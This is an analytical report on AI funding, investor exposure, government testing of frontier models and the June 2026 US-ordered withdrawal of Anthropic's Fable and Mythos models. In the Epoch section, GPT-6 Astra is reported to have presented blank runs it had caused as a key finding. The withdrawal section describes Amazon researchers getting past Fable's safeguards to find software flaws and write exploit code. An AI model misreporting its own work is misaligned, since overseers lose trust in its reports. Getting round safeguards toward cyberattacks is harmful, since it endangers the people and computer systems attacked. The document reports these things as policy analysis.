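The machines have become far more expensive, so developers depend more on outside money than the early laboratories did. A data center campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that leases and other deals commit Anthropic to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The proceeds of its record share sale would cover the first year of those commitments but less than a tenth of the total.

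Haigh thought the lack of a commercial product was perhaps the most important of his reasons, and that has changed greatly. Companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, according to the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Customers who find the technology useful can ignore an official report that it is weak. But their payments don't yet cover the developers' costs. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have each lost more money than they have made, so all three still have to persuade somebody to pay for growth.

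### Who still depends on public grants

If an official review persuaded governments to stop funding AI research, universities would suffer most. About 80 per cent of the NSF's money goes to colleges and universities (Widder 2026, *IMHO*). The agency made 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, a fall of 21 per cent.

Nobody had issued a finding of weakness about AI before that fall, and the administration calls AI a priority. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI out of a total of $4.9 billion, the same amount for AI as in the previous year's request. This is more than the $517 million in the table because the two documents count overlapping programmes differently. In its 2026 request, the NSF planned to cut AI spending in its computer science directorate from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million, and to raise it in biology from $20 million to $50 million. This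 suggests a shift from research on AI itself towards using it in other sciences.

Congress has so far protected the NSF from the largest proposed cuts. Its research account was $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, although Widder calculates that the six traditional research directorates lost 16 per cent as money moved elsewhere in the agency. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting the whole agency's budget by 55 per cent, according to R&D World. Senators instead proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The House did not propose an increase, and the two chambers have until 11 December to agree on a budget or extend current funding.

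Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) also describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which grant proposals the government funds. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended it as a way to support bolder ideas. The rule would make it easier for an administration to act quickly on an unfavourable assessment of a field, because it would no longer have to persuade panels of specialists.

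Public computing facilities are also vulnerable, some more than others. Under the President's 2026 proposal, the NSF's spending on high-end computing facilities and their uses would have fallen from $207 million to $40 million, while the Department of Energy's would have fallen only from $772 million to $745 million. The NSF cut would have badly hurt university researchers who cannot afford commercial computing. The Energy Department's cut would have had little effect on its own laboratories.

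Much independent safety research relies on charitable donors and small public programmes. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, started a £15 million fund for outside research on controlling AI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI programmes received about $47 million that year. If an official assessment found AI capabilities weak and led to general cuts in public AI spending, some of the people who check the companies' work could lose their funding while the companies carried on.

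The effects of such cuts might take years to appear. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, describes the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that the American cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect because projects already approved ran their course. Federal AI spending rose steeply in the mid-1980s, so the earlier cuts probably don't explain the AI winter that followed. But a delay is plausible, since a university that admits fewer doctoral students in 2026 will supply fewer researchers in the early 2030s, including to AI companies.

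### What a government could withhold from private developers

Governments control several things that frontier developers want, even though they pay for little of the research.

| What it could withhold | An example | Why it falls short of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models | The company has many other customers |
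| Chips | Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China | The limits target foreign developers, who look for substitutes |
| Building permits and power | Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Loans and guarantees | In November 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout for AI | Private lenders are still willing |

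The order to stop using Anthropic's products followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its defence contract was worth up to $200 million, a small loss compared with the $81 billion that investors paid for its shares nine months later. Such an order may frighten off other customers, particularly firms that sell to the government, but this one did not stop Anthropic from raising money.

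Chips could be a much stronger means of control, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without them and Nvidia has few rivals. US administrations have restricted China's access to chips but have not tried to cut off a leading American developer. They would need a legal basis other than export controls to do so.

Permits and power connections may matter more in the near future. A 200-megawatt data-centre campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 American households and needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, so it cannot open without the consent of utilities and local officials. In November 2026 Texas and Georgia, which had both offered incentives for data centres, elected governors who had promised to stop new construction. Neither has taken office, and it is unclear how much a governor could block alone. This opposition comes from a public backlash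 against the buildings, and officials can act on it without an assessment of what AI can do.

Sacks made his statement about a bailout after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that government backing could help pay for chips. The company later withdrew the suggestion. The government does help indirectly. That same month, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Refusing such loans would make new power stations slower and more expensive to build, but most of the money for data centres comes from elsewhere.

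### Investors as the new sponsors

Investors can leave much faster than a government agency can, but the effect on the company depends on the kind of investor. When someone sells Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange, the buyer pays the seller, and the company keeps the money it raised in November. A falling share price hurts the company later, when it wants to sell more shares or uses them to pay its staff. A lender who refuses a new loan can stop a building project within months.

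Lenders are becoming more important. The capital spending of Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies should exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they are turning to leases, joint ventures and borrowing. Often a separate company owns the data centre and borrows against the rent promised by a large technology firm. This arrangement brings in pension funds, insurers and others who would never finance an AI laboratory directly. It also hides some of the risk, because the debt does not appear in the technology firm's own accounts.

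Shareholders have unusually little say over Anthropic. A trust set up to look after the company's public mission can choose a majority of the board. Investors who thought the research was going badly would find it hard to order a change of direction, so their main option would be to stop funding the company.

### Reports that moved share prices

The largest market reaction to a finding about AI followed evidence that the technology might be cheaper than people had thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its market value, or about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

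Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, so it was a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model from scratch. The large technology companies did not cut their capital spending, which passed $400 billion that year, and Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

A finding of weakness had a smaller effect in August 2025. *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. As news of the report spread, shares in Nvidia fell about 3.5 per cent and those in the software company Palantir about 9 per cent on 19 August. The report was only one possible cause, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI.

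The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences. This sample may not represent companies in general. The researchers counted a specialised tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is partly a matter of opinion. Many projects had also had little time to produce such an effect.

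Project NANDA's report found that 60 per cent of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put a tool into successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, 50 per cent had run a pilot and 40 per cent had succeeded, a rate of four in five. Many newspapers misreported these findings as showing that 95 per cent of pilots had failed. The report's researchers also had a stake in its conclusions, because Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents and the report recommended tools of that kind.

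No public body had commissioned either publication, so neither was an official capability assessment. Share prices can also move as much without any new finding about the technology. On its first day of trading, Anthropic opened at $111.50 a share, which valued it at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or $1.75 trillion. The fall in its value that afternoon was about 60 times the government's yearly spending on AI research. Investors had been nervous before the sale, partly because Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for reasons unrelated to its products.

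### Official financial warnings

Central banks have commented more on the share prices of AI companies than on what AI can do. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and said that technology companies focused on AI looked particularly expensive. On the same day Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share prices with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In March 2026 the IMF's magazine published an opinion piece on whether the AI boom was a short-lived bubble or a lasting rise in productivity (IMF, 2026), but the Fund did not adopt it as a warning of its own.

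Spending continued to grow after these warnings, and the five large companies are forecast to spend twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. The Bank of England doesn't fund AI research, so it had no grants to withdraw. But it could require British banks to hold more capital against risky loans, which would make borrowing for data centres more expensive without the Bank having to judge whether the models work.

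### Will the money last?

Those who expect a bust can make a good case from the financing alone. The large companies are spending more than their operations bring in, and the developers who rent the data centres are losing money. Lenders are relying on many years of rent from tenants whose income is uncertain. The wider economy has yet to show much benefit. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites one measure of American productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines are working, that grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

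Chips also lose their value quickly, unlike railways or power stations. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus needs $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power supply. Suppose the owner wants a return of 8 per cent, the buildings last 25 years and the equipment lasts five. The formula for turning the cost of a wave power station into equal yearly payments gives:

- Equipment: 0.250 × $5.6 billion = $1.40 billion a year
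- Buildings and power supply: 0.094 × $2.6 billion = $0.24 billion a year

The campus must then earn about $1.6 billion a year before it pays for electricity or staff. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the figure rises to $2.4 billion. These lifetimes are illustrative, but they show why lenders worry about the technology improving as well as failing. Better chips could leave lenders with buildings full of equipment that nobody wants to rent at the old price.

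People who don't expect a bust point to demand. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was double that of a year earlier, and it forecast about $130 billion for the next one. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and sold 980 million at $83. Carollo and colleagues find that companies and consumers are adopting AI rapidly, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. Nvidia's sales are the weakest of this evidence because they are largely the same capital spending, recorded by the seller. They show that technology companies still want chips, but demand from those companies' own customers has to justify the purchases.

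A bust might also do less damage than the size of the boom suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of American output. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised output by only 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment adds much less to growth once they subtract imports. Including the rise in share prices brings Furman's estimate to 0.6 per cent. If the construction boom and the share-price gains both disappeared, he estimates that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession".

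Furman cautions that this is one model, and its assumption that a bust would mirror the boom may be wrong. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a fall in their share prices would reduce many people's savings at once. Defaults on data-centre loans could also spread in ways that a model of spending and share prices does not include.

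Slower growth in funding would affect AI research less than losing it altogether. The pessimists' evidence gives reason to expect a sharp fall in construction, and perhaps the failure of a developer that cannot pay its rent. It gives less reason to expect every funder to leave, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have profitable businesses besides AI. If the five large companies halved their capital spending from the level forecast for 2026, they would still spend about $400 billion a year, as much as in 2025 and more than four times as much as in 2020.

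## Whether a test could now find frontier AI not worth funding

A government committee would need evidence that frontier AI does too little for its cost before finding it not worth funding. ALPAC gathered such evidence by comparing machine translations with human ones and putting a price on the difference. Governments now test AI models far more often than anyone tested translation systems in the 1960s, but mainly for danger. Most of the evidence on whether AI is worth its cost comes from private researchers.

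### The official testers

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that tests frontier models.

| Tester | Who runs and funds it | What it mainly looks for | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Security risks, and how foreign models compare with American ones | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models |
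| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Breaches of the AI Act and risks to society at large | Legal power to demand access, since August 2026 |

No research grant depends on the test results. The British department and the Commission both fund AI research as well as testing it, so either could tie funding to assessment, as the Science Research Council did when it commissioned Lighthill. But their testers look for dangers, so a model that did nothing useful would pass most of their tests.

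CAISI comes closest to measuring general ability, but it is small and in some disorder. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

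Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring more money. It would already have been awkward for the centre to declare the industry's products not worth buying, because NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

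CAISI also needs the companies' help. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Some tests require versions the public cannot get, with certain safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. A company that expected a damaging verdict could decline to supply such a version. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the document was still unpublished.

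ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. The halt was not complete, since NIST lists an item on a Chinese model released in August and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", open for comment until February 2027. Researchers usually measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, by comparing people who have the tool with people who do not. Testers apply the method mainly to dangerous tasks, but it would suit a modern ALPAC well if applied to ordinary office work.

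### Eight months behind

CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with three American models. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects and committed to them beforehand, so it could not pick tests by their results. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the nine benchmarks, along with the overall scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
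|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

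p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescaled ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

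CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it only about two months behind. The model did well on public tests but much worse on some that developers could not study in advance, including the program-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. A committee that relied on developers' published scores would therefore have reached a much more favourable verdict.

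DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI thought most comparable, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. In September 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models 35 per cent more expensive on average than a comparable American one, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used that earlier evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", as NIST records. CAISI still published the 2026 cost result, which was less convenient for the administration, but it did so before its staff began reporting to the White House.

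The comparison ranks models against one another, so it cannot show that frontier AI as a whole is too weak. CAISI did not estimate what a person would charge for the same tasks, and agencies do not pay people to answer school competition problems. A narrow lead over China would also be a strange reason to cut American research. When British officials thought Japan was getting ahead in 1982, they increased spending.

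### What an ALPAC of 2026 would find

A new committee would have trouble dismissing AI's best work. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, was found with AI. But ALPAC judged machine translation only on its practical promise. A committee that followed the same rule would treat the proof as evidence of ability and still ask whether AI does ordinary work well, quickly and cheaply enough.

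A test of the quality of frontier AI's work would find plenty of failures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave several models pieces of its own work to do and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models.

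Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch's pass mark is as strict as that of ALPAC, which failed any output that needed a human editor, but work that meets four-fifths of the requirements may still save an employee a lot of time.

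The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. According to The Decoder, it uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients had paid freelancers an average of $600 each. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with better models. A committee that wanted a discouraging number could still truthfully report that AI had failed on about five projects in six.

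Google researchers looked for failures on much easier tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers used these attempts to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a group four times.

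| Model | Correct on one try, % | Correct on all 16, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

These results are a good reason not to let most models work unsupervised on anything important, but they are weaker evidence that people would do better. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy work in general. The people who tried one question from each final group got 90.8 per cent right, and 12 of the 18 models beat that figure on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could be right 16 times, but a person with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would get four questions in a row right only 68 per cent of the time.

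People and models make different mistakes. The human volunteers had most trouble with logic and arithmetic and least with pictures, whereas about 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading an image. An employer can therefore use a model for text and have staff interpret the images.

Frontier AI would be harder to criticise for its speed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulated test of operating a computer, compared with 75 minutes for an earlier model, and succeeded more often. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they leave out the time people spend checking. The Air Force's translation computer was also fast, but its documents typically took months because they had to wait for editors.

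Running a model is cheap compared with professional work. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $40 for every million it writes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A job that involves reading two million tokens and writing 200,000 therefore costs $24. The same job would cost about $4 with DeepSeek V4, at the prices CAISI lists. Even so, many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

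### AI-written code and the people who check it

Programming is probably the closest modern counterpart to translation, because a machine produces text quickly and a person then has to check it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products or may reach users later. But the gap suggests that deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it now slow the work more than writing the code does.

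*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more favourable result. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about serious faults, although the same share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals. The order may also have inflated the count, since a developer with a quota can split one change into two. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues counted code changes, while Demirer and colleagues also counted finished software.

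ALPAC's equation, which set the saving from cheap machine output against readers' extra time, needs only small alterations to fit this work:

S = CH − CM − W·(TM − TH)

- S is the saving on one change to a program.
- CH is the cost of paying a programmer to write it.
- CM is the cost of running the model.
- W is the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time.
- TM is the number of hours people spend instructing the model and checking and correcting its code.
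- TH is the number of hours they would spend checking a colleague's code.

The hours and wages below are invented. Suppose programmers and reviewers both cost $100 an hour and the change would take a programmer four hours, so CH is $400. The model costs $24, as in the example above. People spend 1.5 hours on the model's version and would have spent half an hour on a colleague's. The saving is $400 − $24 − $100 × (1.5 − 0.5) = $276.

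| Change to the illustrative assumptions | Saving |
|---|---|
| None | $276 |
| The model costs ten times as much | $60 |
| A programmer would have needed two hours, not four | $76 |
| Instructing, checking and correcting take 4.5 hours, not 1.5 | −$24 |

Whether the company saves money depends more on people's time than on the price of the model, which would have to rise more than twelvefold to wipe out the saving. Switching to DeepSeek V4 would save another $20 a job, but the company would lose all of that if the cheaper model's code took 12 minutes longer to check. ALPAC's result also depended on how long people took to read machine output, and ALPAC probably overestimated that time.

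The equation also assumes that the reviewers accept the code in the end. If they accept it with probability p, and otherwise throw it away and ask a programmer to start again, the saving becomes:

S = p·(CH + W·TH) − CM − W·TM

With the same numbers, the company breaks even when p is about 39 per cent, assuming reviewers spend the full hour and a half before giving up. If they can recognise a failure within 15 minutes, the break-even falls to about 15 per cent, and a tool that failed four times in five would still save a little money. A low pass rate on a test like the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't alone show that a tool is uneconomic. The committee would also need to know how quickly a client can tell good work from bad.

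Code has an advantage over ALPAC's translations because only one or two reviewers need to read it, though millions of people may run it, whereas every reader of a bad translation lost time. But a fault the reviewers miss affects all those users, and the equation leaves this out, much as ALPAC's left out misunderstanding. The equation also counts every change as worth making, which the results on releases and downloads give some reason to doubt.

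In the 1960s the agencies that paid for translation research were also the main readers of the translations, so one calculation could guide both whether to fund the research and whether to use machine translation. Companies that buy AI today can do the calculation with their own wages and the time their staff spend checking the output. Some will find that AI costs more than it saves and stop paying, while others will continue, and a committee's average would be of little use to either group.

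### How long a verdict would last

The newest Air Force samples in ALPAC's report were two years old when it came out. A committee reporting in December 2026 on output of the same age would be judging models from the time of OpenAI's o1. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats o1 as the first frontier model to support reasoning, meaning that it works through a problem before answering. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

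A verdict would last longer if it rested on evidence of a limit that new models could not easily overcome, as Minsky and Papert's proof about simple perceptrons did. The closest thing to such a limit in the recent tests is the models' weakness with images. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon think for longer, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. More computation while answering evidently does little for a model that has misread a picture. Newer models score much higher on vision, however. Anthropic's strict score rose from 30.5 per cent with Fable 5.1 to 62.4 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's from 73.9 with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

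If scores stopped rising for two or three years, a finding of weakness would be much harder to dismiss. These results show no sign of such a plateau yet, but the tests measure progress on selected tasks, and progress could slow on the open-ended work where Epoch found the models weakest.

A committee would also be judging only what the companies chose to show it, and the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. In CAISI's July assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to selected organisations, scored 80 per cent on CAISI's private program-rewriting test, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. A finding based on public models could be out of date on the day it appeared, although a committee would be right to discount abilities that a company described but would not let anyone test.

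Frontier AI also has too many uses for any single task to represent it. ALPAC could nearly judge all of American machine translation by examining one task, translating Russian into English. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A committee could combine many tasks into one number, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks it chose. Kan and colleagues, for example, deliberately built their benchmark from fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and left out government work. A committee concerned with public spending might want to do the opposite.

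### Ending one programme

A verdict that doesn't last, or doesn't cover every use, can still end a particular programme. Lighthill's critics could point to mistakes in his survey within months, but British AI groups were still short of money for about a decade. An agency that funds one AI system needs to know only whether that system does its job, and may be right to stop funding it if it doesn't.

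The British government did something like this with its welfare system. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including A-cubed, meant to help jobcentre staff steer people into work, and Aigent, meant to speed up disability payments. Officials acknowledged internally that such systems were hard to make reliable and to test thoroughly. The case is only a rough parallel with ALPAC, because it is unclear how far poor performance, rather than cost or a change of priorities, explains each decision. The government did not give up on AI in general. Two weeks before the Guardian's report, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced a plan to use much more AI across government.

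American agencies are getting better tools for making such decisions. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. This is the closest link between CAISI's tests and a spending decision, though the money is for products rather than research. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has also started a separate programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

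A health agency could cancel a project that relied on a frontier model if the model got a bad grade in genomics. The university group running the project might lose most of its income, while the company that made the model would lose one customer and could submit its next model for the same test a few months later.

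## Official findings of danger and the AI withdrawals of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials feared that people could use the models to attack computer systems. Both models were back by 1 July.

A government that finds a model dangerous can stop the developer from releasing it, training a more capable one, or getting research funding. A company that cannot release a model loses sales, but its researchers can keep working and may even use the unreleased model in their research. Nearly all government actions in 2026 concerned releases.

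### The June order

In April, Anthropic had announced an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes growing concern in government about such abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

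Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

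Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require licenses for developing or releasing models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. The order cuts no research budget, and it calls for officials to look for existing grant money that could go to people building AI tools to detect software flaws.

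Days later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross about the reported instruction, in a letter that Budd's office published. Because of the instruction, CAISI had no public role that month in deciding whether an American model was safe.

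### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards and released it to everyone on 9 June. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

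On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. By Anthropic's account, they gave it a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

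Lutnick's letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services might use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

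The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that Lutnick relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. To use either, he had to treat a person abroad typing a question to a model in an American data centre as receiving an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

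### How strong the evidence was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the results of testing other models on the same material. Some weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the demonstration, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

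Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Its main outside support came from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. She had read Amazon's report because Anthropic gave it to her. But the government has published nothing that contradicts Anthropic or Moussouris. CAISI's staff also tested Fable's original safeguards and an improved version, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were extremely strong.

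Officials had a better argument than this evidence suggests. Anthropic itself considered Mythos too dangerous for the public, and only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos. The Center for AI Safety points out that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might pose risks that would lead a government to intervene if they came from any other technology. On the Friday, nobody in the White House could know whether Amazon had found a small gap or the first sign of a large one. Switching a model off for a few days while experts find out does much less harm than a wave of successful attacks.

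This argument justifies a short suspension better than one of nearly three weeks. Some of the government's stated reasons also concerned Anthropic's behaviour more than Fable's abilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint about how the company responded to the warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

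It is doubtful that an official capability assessment led to the withdrawal. Amazon wrote the report that prompted it, and no public body had commissioned that report. If government experts checked the report before Lutnick signed his letter, they had less than a day to do so. The 2014 pause on risky virus research also came before any assessment, but in that case the government published a definition of the research it was stopping.

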